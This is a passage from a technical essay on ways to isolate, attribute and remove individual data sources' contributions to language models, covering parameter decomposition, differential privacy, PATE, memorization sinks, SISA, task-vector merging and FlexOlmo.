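- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as little computation as possible. In practice, it should affect few layers and have low rank, meaning that its matrices read from and write to few independent directions.

The method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, trains the components to meet all three. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up only the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the components so that the output matches the original network's. Two other loss terms enforce faithfulness and simplicity.

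Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

The first of these results relates to the earlier example of three features in two dimensions. The matrix W that writes the features into the layer has columns w₁, w₂ and w₃. A correct decomposition gives each feature its own component, which contains that feature's column and zeros elsewhere. Deleting the first component stops the network from writing feature 1 and leaves w₂ and w₃ unchanged. Projecting out direction 1, by contrast, erased features 2 and 3 whenever both were active.

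Deleting the component removes the feature cleanly but still doesn't reproduce the reference model. Directions w₂ and w₃ remain in the arrangement that made room for the deleted feature, 120 degrees apart, so they continue to interfere with each other.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the successor method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), to a small language model. VPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary).

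VPD also has a stricter test for what the network can do without. The output should stay about the same when any combination of the dispensable subcomponents is switched fully or partly off, not only when all of them are off together, and training searches for the combinations that change the output most. This discourages feature splitting, because if VPD replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies, leaving the nine dispensable ones on would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it kept using about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. In the two activation-based methods they tested for comparison, the number in use grew with the number available.

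Their main test used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The smallest Gemma 2 model with published sparse autoencoders is about 30 times larger. VPD divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to coordinating conjunctions. The researchers edited how the model predicts emoticons by changing a few subcomponents.

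The decomposition is less exact when parts are missing. The original model's loss was 2.71, and all the subcomponents together gave 2.72. With only the subcomponents that VPD rated as important, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. The stricter test also fails if the search for a harmful combination of supposedly dispensable subcomponents runs long enough. The output's KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of difference, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. It was 67 for a network with all of these matrices set to zero.

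Selective use needs a similar guarantee, because the company would switch off whole groups of subcomponents and expect the rest to work. The searches above look for the worst combination, and an ordinary selection of sources would probably do far less damage, but the company would still have to test the selections it wanted to offer. Unlike switching latents, deleting subcomponents changes the weights, so a company could publish the edited model.

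### From mechanisms to sources

Sparse autoencoders find features and parameter decomposition finds mechanisms, but many sources may have contributed to a single feature or mechanism. For example, one subcomponent in the Goodfire study responds to the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers. It corresponds to a genre, so the network would use it for papers from two rival journals.

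Giving every component the name of one source wouldn't solve this. By the reference-model test, the company needs to know which combinations of sources would have produced the component:

| Component | Sources that would produce it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of English grammar | Any one source | When no source is left |
| An election result | The newspaper or the web | When both have gone |
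| An exclusive report | The newspaper | When the newspaper leaves |
| A mechanism that links a reported fault to patients' devices | The newspaper and the hospital together | When either leaves |

For a small model, researchers could find these rules by training it with and without a source, decomposing both versions, and seeing which components disappear when the source is left out. The comparison fails if the components change from run to run for reasons unrelated to the data. VPD's stable number of components is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the components themselves are the same. Researchers would first have to decompose several models trained on identical data to see how much the components vary by chance.

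Leaving out one source at a time isn't enough either. The grammar rule and the election result would both survive each single removal, and separating them would require a model trained without either the newspaper or the web. For a large model, even one retraining defeats the purpose, so researchers would have to estimate the rules. They could apply data attribution to a component's strength instead of to an answer, though attribution has been less accurate when large amounts of data are removed.

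Even with correct rules, the arrangement of the remaining features would still need repair, as in the example with three directions. A short period of training on the retained sources might repair it, but the company would have to repeat that training for every selection of sources, and would again need a reference model to know whether it had worked.

The company did have the missing information during training, when it knew which source every sample came from.

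## Separating common knowledge from source-specific knowledge

A single newspaper article can contain English grammar, a national election result and an exclusive report. Only the exclusive should be removed if the newspaper withdraws its data, so knowing the source of every training sample isn't enough to determine what belongs in the newspaper's part of the network. OpenMined's general separability hypothesis is that a network can keep common knowledge in the shared part and source-specific knowledge outside it.

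### An unclear boundary

OpenMined treats common knowledge as both widespread and unowned. Grammar and the principles of arithmetic fit both descriptions, but much else fits only one. The hospital's standard discharge wording is widespread, appearing in every patient's record, but it comes from a single source. Nobody owns the fact that Paris is the capital of France, yet OpenMined lists it as source-specific.

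Facts that appear in only some sources are harder to place. Suppose 7 of 20 sources report a product recall. If the fact is stored in the shared part, it wrongly remains after all seven withdraw. If it is stored in one source's part, it disappears when that source leaves, although six others still report it. A separate part for every combination of sources would solve this, but 20 sources have more than a million combinations. The simplest correct arrangement is to store the fact seven times, once in the part for each source that reports it.

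Skills make the two kinds of knowledge even harder to separate, because a network learns them from specific facts. A model trained on the hospital's records of thousands of individual cases may learn to recognise a disease from its symptoms. The skill doesn't depend on any single case, and it works on patients outside the records. Like Welsh grammar in the earlier example, it is source-specific only as long as no other source teaches it.

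### Differential privacy as a filter

OpenMined proposes differential privacy as the means of finding the boundary. In the definition that Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, use, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

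Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality has the same form as the test for approximate removal, but it applies to the original training, before anyone withdraws data. If a model trained without a certain example would give a particular answer with a probability of one in a million, then training on the example with ε = 2 and a negligible δ can raise that probability to at most about 7.4 in a million. If no other example contains an exclusive report, the model will almost never reproduce that report.

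The usual way to meet this bound changes the training step in two places. The program first *clips* each sample's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds random noise to the sum:

new weight = old weight − η × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(gₙ) + noise) / n

In the earlier example of a training step, a limit of C = 0.3 turns the gradients of −0.2, +0.5 and −0.6 into −0.2, +0.3 and −0.3. No sample can now change the sum by more than 0.3, and the noise hides changes of that size.

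In a batch of three samples, such noise would also hide everything else, so private training needs very large batches. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a billion-parameter language model this way, using about 518,000 text sequences per batch, 100,000 updates, and noise with a typical size of 0.61C in each direction. If 1% of the sequences in a batch push the weights in the same direction, each by the full C, they add 5,180C, and the noise hardly matters. A sequence that takes part in five updates adds at most 5C over the whole run, while the noise in its direction accumulates to about 0.61C × √100,000, or 194C, if we ignore changes in the learning rate. This is why the model learns common patterns but not rare ones.

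Clipping cut the newspaper's gradient from 0.5 to 0.3, and the program discards the other 0.2. Differential privacy only keeps source-specific knowledge out of the shared part, so something else has to learn and store it. OpenMined writes that this knowledge is "naturally isolated outside of the dense features", but its own diagram uses retrieval from an outside store to handle it.

The filter also separates knowledge by how often it is repeated rather than by source. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma, ε ≤ 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of a sequence count as separate units. For a group of k sequences, the general bound on ε is k times as large. An article of three sequences therefore has a bound of 6, which allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 400. For an archive of 1,000 sequences, the bound is 2,000, which is effectively no limit. An exclusive that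 the newspaper repeats in thousands of articles can therefore enter the shared part, while a fact that appears once in each of two sources probably can't. To filter by source, the company would have to clip and hide each source's whole contribution, and with only a few sources, that would also hide nearly everything they had in common.

Experiments suggest that differential privacy can filter out even facts that are repeated hundreds of times. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught the small language model GPT-2 invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. They trained it for 15 passes through the data, and each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without differential privacy, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared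 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below it learned none. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the experiment used only five facts at each frequency, but most facts in the newspaper's archive appear far fewer than 900 times.

VaultGemma recited nothing in a test with about a million passages of its training data, whereas every earlier Gemma model recited some. Its scores, compared with those of an ordinary model of the same size, show what it gave up:

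| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Reasoning about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% |

A filter that removes rare facts should cause a large loss on trivia, as it did here. The loss on HellaSwag is less desirable, because choosing how an everyday scene continues takes little specialised knowledge. VaultGemma scores 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing, while the ordinary model scores 36 points above it. Some of this difference may come from the models' different training data and recipes, but the scores are not evidence that noise and clipping leave common knowledge intact.

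A privately trained model can also make false claims about what it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues prompted models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against the real articles. VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 XL, which is older than the articles, got 39.1%. The researchers found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. If the company built its shared part this way and switched off the newspaper's part, the model might invent news instead of indicating that it had none.

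### Teachers that vote

PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, filters a model's answers instead of its gradients. Papernot and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Divide the sensitive data into disjoint portions and train a separate model, a *teacher*, on each.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example, such as a picture of a digit. Count their votes for each label, add random noise to each count, and keep the label with the highest result.
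3. Train a new model, the *student*, on public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that an answer most teachers agree on can't depend on any one piece of data, because each piece was available to only one teacher. The noise protects against close votes, which a single teacher could otherwise decide. Papernot and colleagues draw it from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, and prove that each noisy vote is differentially private with ε = 2γ. Their experiments used γ = 0.05, so the noise has a scale of 20 votes and ε is 0.1 for each label.

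Suppose 100 teachers choose between two labels. The probability that the first label wins depends on the votes:

| Votes for the first label | Chance that it wins | Chance if one of its voters switches |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 51 of 100 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 1 of 100 | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row represents an exclusive report that only the newspaper's teacher has learned. The label is hardly more likely to win than if no teacher had learned the report.

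Privacy loss, measured by ε, adds up over the labels the student receives. For 100 labels, the standard formula gives an ε of about 5.8. Papernot and colleagues lowered this to 2.04 with a finer analysis that counts less privacy loss for votes in which the teachers strongly agree. Their student recognised handwritten digits with 98.00% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a harder task, the student reached 90.66% at ε = 8.19.

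OpenMined cites PATE as a design that "uniquely supports source attribution via individual teachers". This is true of the teachers if each source trains exactly one. The newspaper can train its teacher alone, and the company can remove the newspaper's contribution to the vote by excluding or deleting that teacher. If no noise is added to the votes, the company could also record which teachers voted for each answer and credit their owners.

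This is not true of the student, the model PATE releases. The student is a single ordinary network trained on the winning labels, with no part set aside for the newspaper and no record of which teacher voted for which label. PATE's privacy guarantee also makes attribution harder. Crediting an answer to the newspaper requires showing that the answer would have been noticeably different without it, and the noise is meant to prevent such differences. The company can't solve this by answering users' questions with the teachers' noisy votes. Papernot and colleagues point out that the noise required grows with the number of predictions until the answers are useless, and that the teachers may retain details of their training data.

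PATE is better suited to building a shared part. Changing all of one teacher's data alters at most one vote, so with one teacher per source, PATE's guarantee covers a whole source, unlike VaultGemma's. If the newspaper withdrew, the student would already be close to a model trained without it, because it learned almost nothing found only in the newspaper's data. But the company has three sources, and noise with a scale of 20 votes would overwhelm the votes of three teachers. The method needs many sources that can each train a teacher for the same task. Its published tests are on classification with a short list of labels, which is much simpler than writing text.

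### Neurons for repeated text

Both filters discard rare knowledge. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to keep it in neurons that an engineer can later delete. They worked with passages that a model memorises because it sees them many times.

They first showed why ordinary training makes such passages hard to remove. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, then deleted the neurons that seemed most responsible for the repeated stories. This harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than it did when the repeated texts contained random strings. Models seem to memorise natural text using the same mechanisms that they use to predict other natural text. For a simplified linear network, the researchers proved that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that separates memorisation from general prediction.

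One remedy is *gradient masking*, a form of gradient routing. Repeated stories update only a reserved group of neurons, and all other text updates only the rest. When Ghosal and colleagues tried this, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinarily trained one, even before any neurons were deleted, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made the predictions even worse, and this effect grew as training went on.

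The second failure occurred even though ordinary text never updated the reserved neurons, because those neurons were still active while the others were learning. Suppose a network's output is s + m, where s is a general weight and m a reserved one, and the right output for ordinary text is 3. If the repeated stories have moved m to 1, training on ordinary text stops when s reaches 2. Deleting m then leaves an output of 2, whereas a network that had never seen the repeated stories would have learned s = 3. Ghosal and colleagues call this *co-adaptation* and prove that it occurs in a two-layer linear network. The same dependence made subtraction from a training log inaccurate, and masking does not remove it.

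Their own method trains the general neurons on every text. In the small model, 70% of the neurons in each feedforward block are general and always active. The other 30% are *memorization sinks*. A fixed rule uses each text's identifier to select 30% of the sinks, and only those sinks are active with that text. Different texts may share some sinks, but a repeated story activates the same ones every time. After training, the engineer switches all the sinks off.

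The method relies on a difference in how networks learn and forget general patterns and specific text, rather than forcing memorised text into the sinks. Many texts reinforce a general pattern, so it stays in the general neurons. Between repetitions of a particular story, other texts overwrite those neurons' weights, and the story's details fade from them. The sinks are active for fewer other texts, so they keep the details better. Once they predict the story well, little error is left for the general neurons to correct. The active sinks change from text to text, so the general neurons can't come to depend on any particular ones.

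With the sinks off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens of general text, with some repeated stories mixed in. Switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between the losses on memorised and new stories, without harming predictions on new stories.

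The removal is only partial by the reference-model test. The loss is 66% of the reference model's, which means that the general neurons still hold part of the repeated stories. The method also requires repeats to be identified. It still worked when 10% of them had wrong identifiers, but isolated much less when 50% did.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that identifiers for domains or topics could let engineers remove whole sources, but they didn't test this. It might work less well than removing a single story. The general neurons gradually lose a single story because most other texts are unlike it, whereas the newspaper's articles resemble one another. Thousands of them would keep reinforcing the newspaper's regular subjects and people in the general neurons, much as repetition lets this information get past a differential privacy filter.

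### Sorting weights by curvature

A trained network may already partly separate memorised text from general skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction.

A direction that the network uses to recite one passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other texts. If its curvature is 100 on that passage and near zero on 999 other texts, its average is only about 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put general mechanisms at the top and recitation at the bottom.

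Since the full Hessian is too large to compute, the researchers approximated it for each weight matrix. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. They then found the main directions of the activations and gradients, and estimated each component's curvature by multiplying the strengths of its input and output directions. In three of the model's 32 layers, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature in two of the feedforward matrices, and deleted the rest.

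Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages. Afterwards it recited 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60.0% for an earlier method that needs a list of passages to forget. The loss on ordinary text rose from about 2.95 to 3.13. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
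|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

These results support a separation between reasoning and recall, but they don't place arithmetic in the shared part, where OpenMined puts it. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact calculation needs specialised directions that few other texts use. In either case, a filter that keeps only widely used directions would damage arithmetic,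 which belongs in the shared part. The method also can't separate the newspaper's rare facts from the hospital's. The researchers don't claim to have erased anything, since further training may bring memorised text back.

### A memory bank for rare knowledge

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple built the division into the model from the start. They combined a small language model, called the anchor, with a large bank of extra parameters. The model uses only a small part of the bank for any one text.

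To organise the bank, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by similarity of content, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to make four levels. Each cluster can have its own block of parameters, which the model adds to its feedforward layers as extra neurons. For a text about pacemakers, the model might fetch one block for medicine, another for cardiology and a third for implanted devices. Training on that text updates only the anchor and those blocks, so the anchor learns from every text and unrelated texts can't overwrite what a block has learned.

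For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained a generic block of the same size as the fetched ones, which the model can use with any text. Averaged over two groups of tests, the scores were:

| Anchor size | Bank size | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
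| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Fetching the right blocks raises scores by about four points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge, as expected if the bank stores rare facts and the anchor stores general skills. The effect was largest for the rarest facts. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the elements that appear least often in the training data, while the model with a bank did so 83% of the time.

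This is the best evidence here for general separability, and the method adds no noise and discards no knowledge. It is weaker evidence for separating sources, because the blocks follow topics. The newspaper's report of a pacemaker fault would update the same blocks as the hospital's notes on pacemakers. In one test, the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, and the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. An operator can therefore switch off a topic, but switching off the newspaper would require blocks trained only on the newspaper. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that data owners could own the matching blocks, but this would work only where all the data in a cluster has a single owner. The anchor would still be an obstacle to exact removal, because it has trained on every document.

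### What sources lose by learning alone

The company could avoid the boundary problem by training a separate, complete model on each source. Each model would then have to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else the sources share from one source's data. Papernot and colleagues note that their teacher models work only if each portion of the data is large enough for the task. A model trained only on a hospital's clipped clinical notes might never learn to write ordinary English.

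The masking experiment measured this loss directly. The repeated stories and the other stories came from the same collection and taught the same language, yet keeping their updates apart made the model worse at predicting new stories. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a network needs some neurons that all texts update if it is to learn general patterns well. The loss may be larger when the sources differ more. OpenMined cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when separate models were trained on dissimilar portions of the data and then averaged.

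A source part has less to learn if the common knowledge is already in place. Pouransari and colleagues tested this on their smallest model by comparing two training schedules with the same total amount of training. When the anchor trained alone for the first half, the finished model scored 40.3% on specific knowledge and 48.7% on common knowledge. When the anchor and the bank trained together from the start, it scored 39.6% and 46.7%.

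## Training the parts separately and combining them

If the company trains the newspaper's part and the hospital's part on separate machines, neither part can contain anything from the other's data. The company then has to combine the parts into one system. It can take a vote among the finished models' answers, add up their weights, mix their predictions word by word, or connect the parts inside one network.

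### Models that vote

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA training, which is short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into S portions, called shards, so that each sample is in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging gradients.
3. Within each shard, add the data in R slices, and save the model's weights before adding each slice.
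4. To answer a question, let the models vote.

To remove a sample, the company finds its shard and slice, loads the weights saved before that slice, and repeats the training from there without the sample. The removal is exact because neither those saved weights nor the other models depend on the sample. For a single request, splitting the data into S shards makes removal about S times as fast as retraining everything, and dividing each shard into R slices multiplies that speedup by up to (R + 1)/2. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, removal is at most about 510 times as fast.

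This gain is much smaller when several deletion requests are handled together. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on purchase records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. The requests are spread across the shards, so most models soon need retraining. Removing 39 randomly chosen samples at once, for example, affects about 17 of the 20 shards.

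To withdraw a newspaper's archive that is spread over all the shards, the company would have to retrain every model. If each source has its own shard, the company only has to delete one model.

Small shards produce weak models. On the purchase records and house numbers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell by 19.45 points, even though the test counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five. Each model had seen only a twentieth of the examples of each class. On this task, starting all the models from the same weights, already trained on other data, reduced the drop to about two points.

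*Deep Partition Aggregation*, or DPA, uses almost the same design to protect against *poisoning*, in which an attacker plants samples in the training data to change a model's answers. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it, DPA uses a hash function to assign each labelled sample to one of k partitions. It trains one model on each partition, without randomness, and takes the majority vote as its answer. Each planted sample lands in only one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

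This gives a guarantee for each answer. Suppose 100 models vote on whether an article reports a recall, and the result is 70 to 30. Each planted sample can move at most one vote to the other side, which reduces the lead by two. With 19 planted samples, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so the answer stays the same. With 20, there could be a tie, which DPA breaks by a fixed rule. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, in which a pattern added to the question triggers the wrong answer, as long as the attack depends on poisoned training data.

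Strong guarantees need many models. On handwritten digits, DPA guaranteed at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted samples. That requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so at least 1,000 models, each trained on a tiny share of the images. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs, DPA guaranteed the same share of answers against nine inserted samples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using every sample in several models, but this makes removal harder because each withdrawal then affects all of those models.

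With one model per source, a lead of three votes would guarantee that no single source could have changed the answer. The company could report this to a user who distrusts the newspaper. But a vote that overrules one poisoned source also overrules an honest source when it is the only one with the relevant information. If only the newspaper reported the pacemaker fault, its model loses the vote, as the newspaper's teacher does in PATE. Majority voting suits models trained on random portions of one dataset, because they have all learned the same task. Models trained on different sources learn different things, so on a question about a patient, the newspaper's model and the web model would outvote the only model trained on the patient records.

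### Adding and averaging weights

The company could instead average the models' weights, which gives a single network the same size as one of them. This works only if weights in the same position have similar functions in each model.

Networks that start from different random weights usually fail this requirement. In one network, the first neuron of a layer might respond to dates and the second to names, while in another the order might be reversed. Averaging them position by position would give two neurons that each respond half to dates and half to names. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change a network's output, as long as the weights leading into and out of each neuron move with it. *Git Re-Basin*, a method from 2022, therefore searches for the reordering that best aligns two networks before averaging them. Reordering can't help if the networks distribute the same features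 over their neurons differently, as the pairs of small networks studied by Longon and colleagues did.

Networks that start from the same public model have their neurons in the same order to begin with. Let θ₀ be the public weights and θᵢ the weights after further training on source i. Their difference, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, is called a *task vector*. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, credit the idea of editing a model by adding and subtracting such vectors to Ilharco and colleagues. The merged model is

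θ = θ₀ + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

where λ sets the strength of the change. With λ = 1/n, this is the average of the n models.

Subtracting a task vector removes its source exactly, unlike subtracting an update from a training log. Both owners start from θ₀, so neither vector depends on the other source. In the earlier one-weight example, training on A alone moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, and training on B alone moves it from 0 to 1.5. The task vectors add up to 2, and subtracting A's leaves 1.5, the same as training on B alone. The company must keep the individual vectors and choose λ without using data it may have to remove.

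Exact removal doesn't make the merged model any good, because the vectors may disturb one another. They don't if the model f satisfies a condition called *weight disentanglement*. For two sources A and B it requires

- f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_A) for every input x from A
- f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_B) for every input x from B
- f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀) for every other input

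and the same must hold when the vectors are scaled up or down. Each vector then changes the output only on its own source's inputs.

A linear model with two weights shows when this happens. Its output is the inner product of the weights and the input, and both weights start at zero. Each source has one input of length 1, for which the correct output is 1. Gradient descent on one example moves the weights only along that example's input, so each source's task vector equals that source's input.

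| | Hospital's input and vector | Newspaper's input and vector | Output on either input, vectors added | Output on either input, vectors averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at right angles | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlapping inputs | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Adding the vectors gives the correct output for both inputs when the inputs are at right angles, but when they overlap, each vector also raises the output on the other source's input, and the sum overshoots. Training on both examples together would have found the weights (1, 0.5), which fit both exactly. Language models aren't linear, but ordinary training tends to make features from different sources overlap, so there is little reason to expect their task vectors to satisfy the condition exactly.

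Even perfect disentanglement would not give joint value. Disentanglement requires the newspaper's vector to have no effect on the hospital's inputs, but the newspaper's report of a pacemaker fault should change the answers to some questions about patients. A question that draws on both sources isn't clearly an input from either, and disentanglement doesn't guarantee a useful answer to it.

Merging models by arithmetic on their weights fails once the models have moved far from their common start. Morrison and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, programming, the use of software tools, and safety. The original model had a mean score of 31.3 on their benchmarks. After relatively short training, averaging the copies' weights produced a model that scored 36.9. When the training included further pretraining on large amounts of specialised text, the merged model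 scored 6.5.

### Mixing predictions

*Branch-Train-Merge* keeps the separately trained models whole and combines their predictions. In the version that Shi and colleagues compared with FlexOlmo, each owner trains a full copy of the public model on its own data. When a user enters a text x, every model i computes its loss Lᵢ(x), which is low if the text resembles what the model has learned. The losses set the models' weights in the mixture:

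wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ(x)/τ) / (exp(−L₁(x)/τ) + … + exp(−Lₙ(x)/τ))

Here τ is a temperature, and a lower value gives the best model more weight. If the hospital's model has a loss of 2 on a question and the newspaper's has a loss of 3, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. At each step of the answer, the system uses these weights to average the models' scores for the next token. It can also save computation by keeping only the best few models.

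The method meets the conditions of removal, independent training and selective use, because the mixture weights come from the user's text and need no training. Unlike a majority vote, it lets one well-informed model dominate. It is weak on joint value because no model receives another's activations. If only the newspaper's model has learned that a device is faulty, and only the hospital's model has learned which patients have it, neither can compute that those patients are at risk. The models could still cooperate through the text they write. If the newspaper's model had enough weight to put the device's name into the answer, the hospital's model could continue with the patients' names. The benchmarks in the FlexOlmo paper don't test this kind of cooperation.

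*Branch-Train-MiX* combines the models more closely, turning their feedforward blocks into experts in a single network and averaging the remaining weights. It then trains the combined network on all the sources together, so the parts are no longer trained independently.

### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo also turns separately trained blocks into experts in one network, but it prepares them to work together before they meet. The training has four steps:

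1. **Public model.** The developers train an ordinary model on public data. In the main experiment it had 7 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens.
2. **Paired training.** Each owner receives the public model and adds a second expert beside the feedforward block in every layer. Both experts start as copies of the public block. The owner trains only the new expert and its part of the router, for 50 billion tokens, and freezes everything else, including attention.
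3. **Router rows.** Each expert has a row in the router's matrix, and expert i's score for a token's vector x is rᵢ · x. Row rᵢ starts as the average of vectors that a separate language model computes from 1,000 of the owner's documents. The owner then trains the row along with the expert, while the public row stays frozen.
4. **Merging.** The operator puts all the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their rows into one matrix. For each token, the four experts with the highest scores run.

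The hospital's expert and the newspaper's are trained separately, but both learn to work with the same frozen public expert and the same attention. According to Shi and colleagues, experts trained without this shared anchor diverge too much to be merged easily.

The frozen public row likewise gives every owner's scores the same reference point, but it leaves one gap. The hospital's row competes only with the public row during training, never with the newspaper's. Any row that scores hospital text above the public row will do, including one that also gives high scores to news. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative constant bᵢ, so the system prefers expert i to the public expert only if

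rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Suppose the public score is 1 and the constant is −0.5. The hospital's row must then score above 1.5 on hospital text, and a row that fits that text only loosely may score lower. The constant is meant to make each row fit its own source more tightly, so that after merging it outscores the other rows less often on text from other sources.

Shi and colleagues first tested the design with the public data and three closed sets, which contained mathematics, educational text and code:

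| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without paired training or router tuning | 38.8 |
| Average of the models' weights | 39.6 |
| Mathematics model alone, the best single model | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts trained on pooled data, equal compute | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts trained on pooled data, equal data | 51.5 |

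Paired training makes the largest difference. The version without it also had no router tuning, so it should be compared with the 46.7 scored without router tuning, a gap of 7.9 points. Removing the constant bᵢ lowered the score by 0.9 points, a small effect given that each subtask had only 100 questions.

As the last two rows show, a model trained on all the same data pooled together beat FlexOlmo by 3.7 points, but its training used twice as much computation. With equal computation, the pooled model was trained on only half the data and did slightly worse than FlexOlmo. In this experiment, then, a company that can't pool its sources would lose a few points at most by using FlexOlmo, and would do far better than with the public model alone.

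A larger experiment with seven closed sets produced the eight-part model mentioned earlier, which averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues don't report a model trained on all the data together for this experiment, so the results don't show whether the loss in performance from splitting grows with the number of sources.

The larger experiment also offers the best evidence of joint value. The combined model beat every single model on 8 of the 11 groups of tests, including general knowledge and scientific literature. On mathematics, poetry and code, the specialist model was better by about 4 to 5 points. Some of the gain may come from matching each question with the right specialist, but a baseline that used a language model to choose one specialist per question scored only 40.8 at best in the smaller experiment. The router instead selects different experts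 at different layers, and Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to this. Unlike the question about the faulty pacemaker, none of the tests required combining facts from two closed sets.

### Does removing an expert remove the source?

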